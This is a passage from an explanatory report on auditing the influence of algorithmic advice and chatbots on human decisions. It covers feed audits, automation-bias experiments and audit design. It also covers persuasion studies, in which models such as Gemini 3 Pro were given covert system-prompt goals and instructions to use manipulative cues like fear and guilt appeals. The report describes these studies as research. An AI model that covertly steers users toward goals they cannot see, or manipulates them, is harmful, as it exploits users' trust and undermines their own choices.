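A mathematical argument links feeds to decisions. In the model, the filter can affect a user's decisions only through the feed. If the best available test can't tell two feeds apart, no test can do better by using the decisions users make after seeing them. Cen and Shah also show that, under some further conditions, their recommended method of estimating $\theta$ corresponds to the "most gullible user", the one whose decisions depend most on the feed. Stubborn users, and users who only skim the headlines, would react less. If even the most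 gullible user would make similar decisions after seeing either feed, the auditor need not worry about the others.

The guarantee rests on strong assumptions:

- The posts in a feed are independent draws from one distribution. Real platforms often choose posts to go together, and the test takes no account of their order, although people look at the top first.
- The auditor's model family is adequate. If the model describes only the topic of each post, two feeds with the same topics and very different slants would pass.
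- The feeds are long. The stated false-alarm rate holds exactly only as the number of posts grows without limit, and with more than one adjustable number the test isn't necessarily the most powerful one.
- The platform lets the auditor run both the filter and the baseline as often as the test requires.

A pass also doesn't rule out a slant, and it can be weak evidence against one when feeds are short or varied. With 10 posts instead of 100, the averages in the vaccination example could differ by about 1.75 before the platform failed. If the posts were more varied, with a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, the averages for feeds of 100 posts could differ by about 1.1. A platform could therefore keep the slant it prefers and pass by mixing in a wider range of posts. Cen and Shah regard this as an advantage because it gives platforms a reason to show more diverse content.

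A failed audit can overstate a filter's influence, because a test built around the most gullible user may flag differences that would hardly influence a real one. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) proposes another black-box audit with a "tolerant" test, which is designed to allow small differences. The result also depends on the baseline. Cen and colleagues admit that if someone follows accounts that spread conspiracy theories, a filter can pass the audit by showing that person more such content.

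Cen and Shah proved theorems and ran no experiments. Their test is best seen as a limit on how far a filter may depart from a baseline, and it doesn't measure how much a platform has influenced its users. Some researchers call that influence the platform's performative power, and measuring it requires data on what users do.

### Why the person and the algorithm belong in one audit

Auditing the algorithm alone can be insufficient, because fair advice can still lead to unfair decisions. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show how this can happen in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*. In their model, a person holds a belief about how two groups differ and updates it after seeing a prediction.

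Suppose that men and women repay loans equally well, but a loan officer believes that men deserve scores 10 points higher. An algorithm that ignores gender gives a man and a woman 60 each. The officer accepts 60 as the average for similar applicants and settles on 65 for the man and 55 for the woman. The officer's 10-point gap remains because a combined figure contains no information about the difference between the groups. Separate figures for men and women, both 60, would give the officer direct evidence against the belief. An officer who gave those figures and the old belief equal weight would cut the gap to 5 points.

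An auditor who examined only the algorithm would therefore prefer the version that ignores gender, or at least find nothing wrong with it, even though the other version leads this officer to fairer decisions. This result depends on the officer's bias being a mistaken belief that the officer will correct. An officer who prefers to lend to men, or whose belief no data could change, would respond differently.

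Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,241 people estimated how well others had done on a maths test. Participants saw the average score of earlier test-takers, either for men and women combined or only for the gender of the person they were assessing. Women had scored higher on average. Participants who saw the combined average rated women lower than men on average, but among those who saw the average for one gender, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

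These results are preliminary, and they fit the model less neatly than this suggests. The researchers had weighted the profiles to match the real mix of test-takers, among whom fewer women than men had degrees. When they compared men and women of similar age and education, people with the combined figures rated them about equally, and the separate figures widened the gap in women's favour. The separate figures therefore brought ratings closer to the true scores but further from equal treatment of similar people. The type of advice changed how people treated each group, which supports testing the pair, but the experiment doesn't show that gender-specific figures are fairer by every standard.

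In *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*, a post on the European Corporate Governance Institute's blog, Gillis argues that many rules require a person to make the final decision but test the algorithm as if no person were involved. A Canadian directive, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases but tests only the automated system's own outputs for bias. She proposes assessing and monitoring the whole decision-making system. The welfare office example also supports her point, since the software was 80% accurate in both halves and the harm came from how the officers used it.

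### The steps of an audit

The audit plan begins by naming the decision and the baseline. Auditors can answer "Does showing the recommendation change whether an officer opens an investigation, compared with the same file without it?" from records, whereas "Does the software affect fraud work?" is too vague. The baseline could also be an older version of the software. If an office has used the software for years, its officers may have lost practice at deciding without it. Comparing advice with no advice then measures how the advice affects those officers now, and can't show how they would have decided if the office had never bought the software.

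The audit plan should also cover timing. *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* (Aránguiz Villagrán, 2022), a guide for the Inter-American Development Bank, recommends an audit at the end of a pilot, when the system is running but only on a small scale, such as in one small city. A much earlier audit can miss effects that appear only in use, and a much later one finds harm only after it has happened.

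The officers then record a first judgement before they see any advice. Guo and colleagues sketch a design in which 200 people each judge 20 defendants' files alone, then judge them again with an AI's recommendation. This produces 4,000 pairs of first and final decisions, enough to sort the changed decisions into helpful and harmful ones. But people sometimes change their minds on a second look even without advice, so some officers should judge the files a second time without an AI's recommendation.

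Recording a first judgement can also change how people use the advice. An experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, which Guo and colleagues reanalysed, compared people who saw a prediction of re-arrest at once with people who made their own prediction first. The second group had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. If the welfare office normally shows the advice first, an audit that requires a first judgement on every file will measure a different procedure from the one in daily use. The auditor should leave one group of files on the normal procedure for comparison.

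Next, a computer withholds the advice at random. Supervisors shouldn't choose the files, because they might hide the advice on easy ones. Researchers have withheld advice at random even in a sensitive setting, with a risk score and a real judge. The auditor has to choose whether to randomise files or officers. If the same officer sees advice on some files but not others, habits learned from the software may carry over to the unassisted files and make the influence look smaller than it is. Randomising officers avoids this but requires more officers.

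When withholding advice would be dangerous, as with an alert about a harmful drug interaction, the software can delay the alert until the doctor has entered a provisional decision. The auditor can then see what the doctor decided without the alert, and the alert still protects every patient.

The auditor also inserts cases with known errors, because in live work the right decision may become clear late or never, and real errors may be too rare to study. For example, if a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have offended. The auditor can take cases whose outcomes are already known and attach advice that is wrong in some and missing in others, as Skitka did with the automated aid in the simulated flying task. These test files have to look ordinary and be fairly uncommon, because officers who see an obvious error every morning will start checking everything. They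 also have to be copies, or carry a hidden mark so that they are stopped before they affect a real person.

The auditor then compares the results across groups and time periods. An average influence of 8 points could mean 16 points in one office and none in another. Useful comparisons include new and experienced officers, the first month and the twelfth, the weeks before and after a software update, and claimants of different backgrounds. The maths experiment shows why the auditor should specify in the plan whether to compare groups as they are or only people with similar files. The auditor should also list the comparisons beforehand, since anyone who tries enough of them will find a striking difference by chance. Aránguiz Villagrán recommends repeating audits periodically.

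The auditor has to put the limit in writing before anyone sees the results, and can register it publicly, as Gillis and colleagues did with their experiment. The limit should apply to harm, since useful advice also changes decisions. The welfare office might require that showing the advice lowers accuracy by no more than 1 point and raises the rate at which officers accept wrong advice by no more than 10 points. The invented results fail both requirements, with a 4-point drop in accuracy and a 30-point rise in accepting wrong advice. The plan must also specify whether the system passes when the data are inconclusive. Under Cen and Shah's test, the platform passes unless the auditor can prove a difference. For decisions about benefits or detention, there is a good case for making the owner show that any harm is below the limit.

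Aránguiz Villagrán recommends pass or fail verdicts wherever possible, because grades create ambiguity. A verdict alone doesn't show by how much a system failed, so the auditor should publish the figures too.

Finally, the plan states what happens when the results cross the threshold. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) lists corrective action, design changes and restrictions on use among the responses to unacceptable manipulation. The same options suit unintended influence. The welfare office might plan to hide the software's advice until officers have entered their own decision, reopen cases in which officers gave up a first judgement to follow the software, and repeat the test within three months. The plan should name the person responsible for these steps, who needs the power to switch the software off.

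### Data, consent and authority

Most of these steps involve changing how people work or using information about them, so an auditor needs more than technical access. The table lists suggested arrangements for each step. Legal requirements vary by country and setting.

| Step | Data | Consent | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the decision and the baseline | System documents, past decisions and a description of how officers work | Usually none | Approval from the head of the office and audit rights in the supplier's contract |
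| Record the first judgement | Time-stamped entries from before the advice appears | Officers know who will see their entries | Power to change the screens and allow extra time |
| Withhold advice at random | A log of which files showed the advice, with the final decisions | Officers know about the trial, and an ethics committee decides whether to ask the people affected | A legal basis for handling similar cases differently |
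| Insert known errors | Settled cases with reliable answers | Officers know that test files exist, but not which ones they are | Permission to insert the files and a duty to remove them |
| Compare groups and periods | Dates, officers and relevant characteristics of the people affected | Consent or another lawful ground for using sensitive data | A data-sharing agreement |
| Set the threshold | Estimates of how much each kind of error costs | Consultation with the people affected | Sign-off by someone independent of the supplier |
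| Respond to a failure | Records that identify the affected decisions | None, but the people affected receive notice | Power to change, restrict or stop the system and reopen cases |

An agency that buys software should secure its audit rights before it signs the contract. Aránguiz Villagrán advises that the contract include these rights, set no limit on the number of audits, and allow a third party to carry them out. The auditor may come from inside or outside the agency but must not have helped develop the system.

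Consent is hardest to get from the people the decisions are about. A claimant can't easily refuse to take part in a test that covers every file in the office, and letting people opt out could leave the auditor with an unrepresentative set of files. Having officers decide old cases again avoids much of the problem because the new decisions affect no one, but officers may take more or less care when they know nothing is at stake.

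Prégent and Grinbaum note that audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. A log of first judgements records every mistake an officer made before getting help. If managers can use it to discipline staff, officers have a reason to enter cautious first judgements, and the audit will no longer measure what they really thought. The auditor should hold the log, replace officers' names with codes and give managers only the totals.

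## Experiments with recommendations and risk scores

Several research groups have run randomised comparisons of decisions made with and without advice. The experimenters often write the advice themselves instead of using a real system, so they know exactly when it is wrong.

Psychologists usually report the results as an effect size, $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If $d$ is 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the higher-scoring group score above the average of the lower-scoring group.

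### Badges and repetition

Agudo and Matute (2021), in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, began by persuading people that an algorithm understood them. The 441 participants answered dummy personality questions and all received the same vague report, which they rated 6.7 out of 9 for accuracy on average. They then saw photographs of eight fictitious politicians for two seconds each and rated their willingness to vote for them. For about half of the participants, four of the photographs carried a badge reading "+90% compatibility". The compatibility scores were made up, and the experimenters varied which faces carried the badge. Participants who saw the badges preferred the candidates who had them ($d$ = 0.56). Those who saw no badges had no preference between the two sets of faces.

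A second experiment tried a hidden method of influence. People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, so the program showed 218 participants four of the faces four times each before the vote. They rated these candidates 4.45 on average and the unfamiliar ones 4.34. This difference ($d$ = 0.11) was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.

The pattern changed when participants rated possible dates. In a third experiment, the badge and the repetition had effects of the same size, but only the effect of repetition was significant. A fourth experiment tested both methods in both settings. The table shows the effect sizes and marks significant results with an asterisk.

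| Experiment | Badge | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Politics (441 people for the badge, 218 for repetition) | 0.56* | 0.11 |
| Dating (280 people, a third of whom saw neither) | 0.24 | 0.24* |
| Politics, repeated (202 people) | 0.49* | 0.26 |
| Dating, repeated (198 people) | 0.21 | 0.41* |

Agudo and Matute conclude that open advice works better in politics and hidden influence works better in dating, perhaps because voting seems a more objective matter. The fourth experiment supports a difference between the two settings, but the effects that missed significance were not zero. When the experimenters reran the political test, repetition had an effect of 0.26, which missed significance but was slightly larger than the significant effect of 0.24 in the first dating test. An auditor shouldn't report that a method has no influence just because one test of it missed significance.

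Participants had only photographs by which to judge the candidates. Agudo and Matute deliberately left out the candidates' parties, which they say probably matter most to voters. They also argue that the more sophisticated algorithms people encounter online can surely have a much stronger influence. That may be true, but voters who know a candidate's party and record need a recommendation less. The experiments show that worthless advice can sway people who have almost no other information.

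### Errors that outlast the advice

People also follow wrong advice when they could easily find the right answer themselves. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked 169 psychology students to diagnose an invented disease from 60 images of dark and light cells. A majority of one colour meant disease, and a majority of the other meant health. Half of the students saw a label above each image with the verdict of a supposed AI. The label was right on 50 images and wrong on the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

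The labels caused students to misclassify about 1.5 more of these ten images on average (2.21 with the labels and 0.69 without, $d$ = 0.59). The errors were probably very unevenly spread among students with the labels, because the standard deviation in that group was 3.17, larger than the average. Some students must have copied many of the wrong labels, while many others copied few or none. Students who made more of these errors also tended to rate the AI as more accurate and more helpful.

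In a second experiment, with 199 people, half classified 60 images with the AI's labels and half without. Everyone then classified 25 more images without labels. Those who had worked with the AI kept making its characteristic errors. Because of this carry-over, hiding advice from experienced users can make the software's influence look smaller than it is.

The evidence that this happens to professionals is weaker. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), which reports that a warning reduces this carry-over, cites a case study of clinicians whose decisions shifted unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. A case study can't easily rule out other causes.

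Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied how a bias passes from people to software and back to people. They first showed 50 people groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65% of the time. The program exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent, and choosing the more common answer more often improved its predictions.

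New participants then did the same task, and saw the program's answer after giving their own. Before they started working with the program, their first answers were "sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to 56.3% while they worked with it ($d$ = 0.84), and reached 61% in the last set of trials. Because they gave these answers before seeing the program's, they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers. Other participants, who saw answers from people instead and knew this, did not become more biased.

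Part of the difference came from whether participants believed their partner was a program or a person. They changed their answer in 33% of cases when the program disagreed with them, but in only 11% when another person did. The figure was 17% when the researchers passed the program off as a person, and 32% when they passed people off as a program.

Most of these systems were built for the laboratory, but Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. They had 100 people choose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing either these pictures or abstract patterns. The pictures increased the bias in people's choices, even though they came with no advice about whom to choose.

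### Why asking people is not enough

Asking people how much a system influences them would be an easier way to audit it. To test how well this works, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what share of the dots on a screen was moving to the right. Participants worked with an accurate algorithm, one that overstated the share by about 25 percentage points, and one that made random errors.

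The biased algorithm raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, and the accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. On a common scale, the two algorithms influenced people equally. But participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them considerably more ($d$ = 0.57). They reported about as little influence from the biased algorithm as from the random one.

These errors ran in one direction, so surveying more people would not have averaged them out, as it would with random errors. It would only have made an auditor more confident that the biased system had little influence. People may have judged the system's influence by the quality of its advice, and assumed they had ignored advice they thought was poor.

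People are also unreliable at reporting whether a system is biased. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, 260 people in a simulated hiring task reviewed applicants' scores, supposedly from an algorithm. For half of the participants, the algorithm gave Turkish applicants 10 points fewer than equally qualified German ones. Only 41% of this group said afterwards that it had favoured Germans, compared with 12% of the group whose algorithm was fair.

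People corrected the biased scores more than the fair ones, but those who made the largest corrections were no more likely to report a bias. Some of them may have fixed individual scores that looked wrong without noticing the pattern. On average, people raised the Turkish applicants' scores by about 2 points, which offset only part of the 10-point penalty, though they also lowered the scores of several German applicants.

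### Doctors and other professionals

Bad advice can mislead experts as well as students and paid volunteers, who might follow it because they lack expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions on the first ten were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

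Experience seems to have helped, but even the experts rated most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in their accuracy from 82% to 46% doesn't measure the influence of the advice, though, because nobody read the mammograms without it. If the experts would have rated only 70% of them correctly on their own, for example, then wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 24 percentage points rather than 36.

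An earlier psychiatry experiment, by Jacobs and colleagues, did include unassisted decisions. According to *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), a summary of research for the French data protection authority, clinicians chose treatments for fictitious patients with or without a recommendation from a machine-learning system. Overall, the recommendations made almost no difference to how well they did, but clinicians who saw a wrong recommendation did worse than those who saw none. The overall result hid this harm, as it did in Skitka's flying task. Clinicians who were more familiar with such systems followed both right and wrong recommendations less often, so they were more sceptical but no better at spotting errors.

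Advice may influence even people who distrust it. In another experiment that Barot describes, by Gaube and colleagues, doctors made diagnoses using advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person, though all of it came from people. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but good advice improved their diagnoses and bad advice worsened them whichever label it had. An auditor who relied on their ratings would have underestimated how much the supposed AI advice influenced them.

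Newer experiments use language models. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians gained almost nothing from a system that far outscored them, which suggests too little reliance or poor use of the tool rather than automation bias. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and doctors may use today's much stronger models differently.

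In another trial, wrong advice from a model misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy, so such training doesn't always prevent these errors. An auditor would need a comparison with untrained physicians to know whether the training reduced them. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI generally comes from smaller or less rigorous studies than the evidence of benefit, and that this evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

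### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may follow advice more readily when it matches what they already believe about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, call this selective adherence. It would undermine the case for human oversight, because reviewers would let through errors that hurt groups they think badly of.

In a test of the idea in the Netherlands, participants acted as school board members and chose which of three new teachers to let go. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that supposedly predicted future performance with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so the two sources always conflicted. Some participants were told that an algorithm had produced the score, and others that human consultants had.

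In the first two experiments, with 1,509 people in total, 11.1% followed the score when it came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from consultants. About 80% instead let go the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by checking whether people were more willing to follow an algorithm than a human expert, and found none. Every group saw a score, so the experiments can't measure the score's total influence. That influence was probably small, because about 8% of all participants let go the third teacher, who had neither the worst score nor the worst written evaluation.

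Most radiologists went along with wrong suggestions, while most of these participants ignored a wrong score. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that the school board members could check the advice more easily. They had a plain written evaluation next to the score, whereas the radiologists had to find the contrary evidence in an image.

The second experiment tested selective adherence by giving the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or a common Moroccan one. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% let her go when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one. The difference was only just significant, and only on a one-sided test ($p$ = 0.04), which counts differences in the predicted direction alone.

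The finding is weaker still as evidence about algorithms. The table separates the two sources of advice.

| Share who let go the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Score from an algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Score from consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |

Most of the gap came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. The difference between the two rows could be due to chance, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reasonably conclude that the source had no clear effect. But for algorithmic advice alone, the gap was only 1 percentage point.

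The design also cannot rule out ordinary discrimination, unrelated to the advice. Some participants may have been readier to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score, but only the teacher with the lowest score ever had a Moroccan name. To separate the two explanations, the experimenters would have needed to give the Moroccan name to a teacher with a high score as well, or to leave out the scores for some participants.

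The third experiment found the reverse. Among 1,203 civil servants of Dutch descent, 5.0% let the low-scoring teacher go when she had a Moroccan name and 8.3% when she had a Dutch one. The survey took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and an algorithm that used nationality had picked out many of them. Many participants mentioned the scandal unprompted, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made them more alert to discrimination. Participants may also have wanted to look fair in a survey by a panel linked to the government, or the earlier finding may have been due to chance.

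Later evidence is inconclusive. *Michael is better than Mehmet* compared people's attitudes to Turkish people with how much they corrected the algorithm's scores. Only one of six correlations was significant, and it was weak. People with more negative feelings were somewhat less likely to report the bias, but the experimenters measured these feelings without varying them, so something else could explain the link.

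Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also describe experiments by Green and Chen in which members of the public predicted reoffending. Participants gave more weight to a risk score when it was high for a Black defendant or low for a white one. Selective adherence is therefore plausible enough to test for, though auditors shouldn't assume they will find it. They can check whether people override the same wrong advice equally often for different groups.

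### From the laboratory to the workplace

Random assignment lets these experiments show whether advice caused a change, how large the change was and whether it lasted, at least briefly, after the advice stopped. But laboratory conditions still differ from those in an office. The hiring experiment took people about 15 minutes on average, and no one's job depended on it. A caseworker who uses the same software for a year may learn where it goes wrong, or may stop checking it.

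Real consequences could make people follow an algorithm's advice more or less closely. A judge who could send someone to jail might read the file more carefully than a volunteer would. But Barot points out that if people blame the algorithm for a decision, the person in charge can feel reluctant to depart from its advice. People also follow advice more closely when they have very little time, and experts tend to rely on algorithms less than novices do. An auditor therefore can't estimate the effect on judges by adjusting an effect measured on students by some standard amount.

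The supposed AI may also have been wrong more often than many systems in use. It erred on 12 of the last 40 mammograms and on 10 of the 60 cell images. Experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, which Barot also summarises, found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to reject its forecasts, even when it made fewer mistakes than human forecasters. Frequent errors in the laboratory could therefore make people more suspicious than they would be at work. People using a system that rarely fails might miss a larger share of its errors, although it would make fewer of them.

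Researchers can run randomised trials in real workplaces. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers, the usual method. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and the reading workload was 44% lower. But the trial compared two whole ways of working, so its detection rates don't show how often a radiologist gave up a correct judgement because the software was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues could study that by planting false suggestions, which would be unsafe when a patient's care depends on the result.

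## Tests of conversational AI systems

An auditor can test how a defendant's age affects a risk score by running the same file through the program twice and changing only the age. This method doesn't work well with chatbots because most generate their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a manipulative reply, an auditor who runs 100 test conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing none.

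A chatbot's replies also depend on what the person writes. Two people who ask about pensions will mention different worries and get different arguments, and each reply affects what they write next. After a few turns, their conversations may have little in common. An auditor therefore can't change one sentence and hold everything else constant, as experimenters can when they test a badge or a label.

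Auditors can run experiments by randomly assigning people to different models, or to the same model with different system prompts. System prompts are instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything, and users normally can't see them. The whole conversation counts as the treatment, so the experiment can show how far a chatbot changed people's decisions, but usually not which part of the conversation changed them.

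### Google DeepMind's study of Gemini 3 Pro

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published nine such experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant gave an opinion or preference on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and answered again. Participants then had two chances to act on their answer, one of which involved money.

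| Subject | Choice | First action | Action involving money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy | Sign a petition | Give part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Split an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser | Invest an extra bonus in the chosen strategy |
| Health | Choose between two food supplements | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

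The campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants thought that they did and that their bonus was at stake.

About a third of the participants talked to a model whose system prompt contained a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues. Another third talked to a model with the same kind of covert goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its prompt prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone. The rest, the control group, read a set of cards that were also slanted. In the finance task, for example, they saw three arguments for one fund and three against the other.

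The table shows some of the results as percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially leaned against the option that the model or the cards promoted.

| Outcome | Slanted cards | Model with a covert goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
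| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model changed opinions more readily than it got people to part with money. Finance was the only subject in which it had a significant effect on the task involving money. The model was also most effective overall in finance, so a company that had tested it only on health questions would have badly underestimated its influence on investors.

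### How to read the odds ratios

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. On public policy, 232 people changed sides and 276 didn't after talking to the model with only a covert goal. Among those who read the cards, 174 changed sides and 379 didn't. The odds ratio is

$$\frac{232/276}{174/379} \approx 1.83$$

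A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. People who talked to the model were about 45% more likely to change sides than those who read the cards (46% compared with 31%). Reading the ratio of 1.83 as "83% more likely" overstates the effect, because ratios of this kind exaggerate differences when an outcome is common. The largest ratio in the study, 4.76, is for people who moved even more of their money into the fund they already preferred. Among those who talked to the model told to manipulate, 49% did this, compared with 17% of the card readers, so it was about three times as likely.

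The slanted cards argued for the same outcomes as the model, so an odds ratio measures how much more the conversation influenced people than a one-sided leaflet would have. It doesn't measure the model's total influence, because no group received either balanced information or no information.

The influence that an audit measures depends on what the control group receives. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations with GPT-4o to a persuasive 200-word message that GPT-4o had written. The conversations changed opinions by 2.9 percentage points (41%) more than the message did. These figures imply that the message moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. An auditor would therefore report an influence of about 3 points if the control group read the message, and about 10 if it received no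 persuasion.

On health, people who already leaned towards the promoted supplement were less likely to strengthen that preference after talking to the model that had only a covert goal than after reading the cards (an odds ratio of 0.73). The model may still have influenced them, because the health cards it was compared with looked like reviews from other users and changed more minds than the cards on other subjects did. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because of its safeguards on medical topics.

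### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

On public policy, 30.3% of the replies from the model told to manipulate contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as an appeal to fear. So did 8.8% of the replies from the model that was given a covert goal but not told to manipulate. Even so, the two models did not differ significantly in any of the four policy outcomes.

One possible reason is that some cues put people off. People changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned some other group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, though. A model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

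Another likely reason is that the model had other ways to persuade people. The researchers counted every change of mind in the promoted direction, whether it came from a guilt trip or a sound argument. To isolate the effect of manipulation, they would have needed another group in which the model argued openly and honestly for the same option.

The cue counts are also uncertain. A second language model did the counting. It judged about 95% of clear examples correctly, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. Experts who reviewed some of the difficult cases agreed with the model slightly more than with the human raters, but did not agree much with either. People disagree about what counts as an appeal to guilt, so no judge could have been very accurate.

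In the health task, the instruction to manipulate did seem to matter, since 55% of participants changed sides with it and 41% without it. But nobody counted the cues in those conversations. Participants also rated the model told to manipulate as more knowledgeable about health, so the difference may have arisen because that model was better to talk to.

### The results from India

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more willing to take the actions on offer, including those that cost money, though fewer of them strengthened their original opinions. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the results of a test in one country may not apply to another.

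The researchers don't explain the difference between the countries, and these comparisons can't show whether the model influenced Indians more or less than other people, because each country's figure combines people who talked to the model with people who read the cards. Suppose 30% of people in one country and 10% in another donate, whether they talked to the model or read the cards. The countries would differ by 20 points, even though the model had no more effect than the cards in either country. Some of the materials also differed. Indian participants considered policies such as a reform of farm subsidies and chose between Indian funds. An auditor should instead compare people who talked to the model in each country with a control group from the same country.

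### Information as a means of persuasion

If manipulative cues explain little of a chatbot's influence, the amount of information it gives seems to explain the rest, at least for political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and gave the models different instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction. Giving the models personal information about users, which many people fear would make them far more persuasive, added less than half a point on average.

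The most persuasive settings also tended to produce the least accurate claims. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But being false didn't seem to make claims more persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

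Hackenburg and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart. The newer version changed opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the older one, but a smaller share of its claims were accurate, by about 13 percentage points. The two versions had the same name and, as far as anyone outside OpenAI could tell, the same size. An auditor's report on a chatbot should therefore name the exact version tested and have an expiry date.

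*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June 2026, tested whether models could persuade better than skilled people. Participants chatted by text with either a model or a person who tried to change their opinion. The control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics, so the results measure the total influence of the persuasive conversations.

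| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | The models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, and they could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the model that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

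The models wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made a model roughly match the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This supports the idea that models persuade by making many claims, although the restriction also changed the pace and feel of the conversation.

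Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A company that relied on user complaints to find inaccurate persuasion would miss most of it.

Most of the influence had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. An audit that measures opinions only at the end of a conversation will overstate the conversation's lasting effect, but it could still understate the effect of a chatbot that someone consults every day.

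### Opinions and actions

Most experiments on persuasion measure stated opinions, but auditors usually care more about behavior. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to give their name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, talking to a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

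The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Telling a model to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but affected signing mainly among people who already did. An auditor who measured only opinions would therefore miss a chatbot that led existing supporters to sign.

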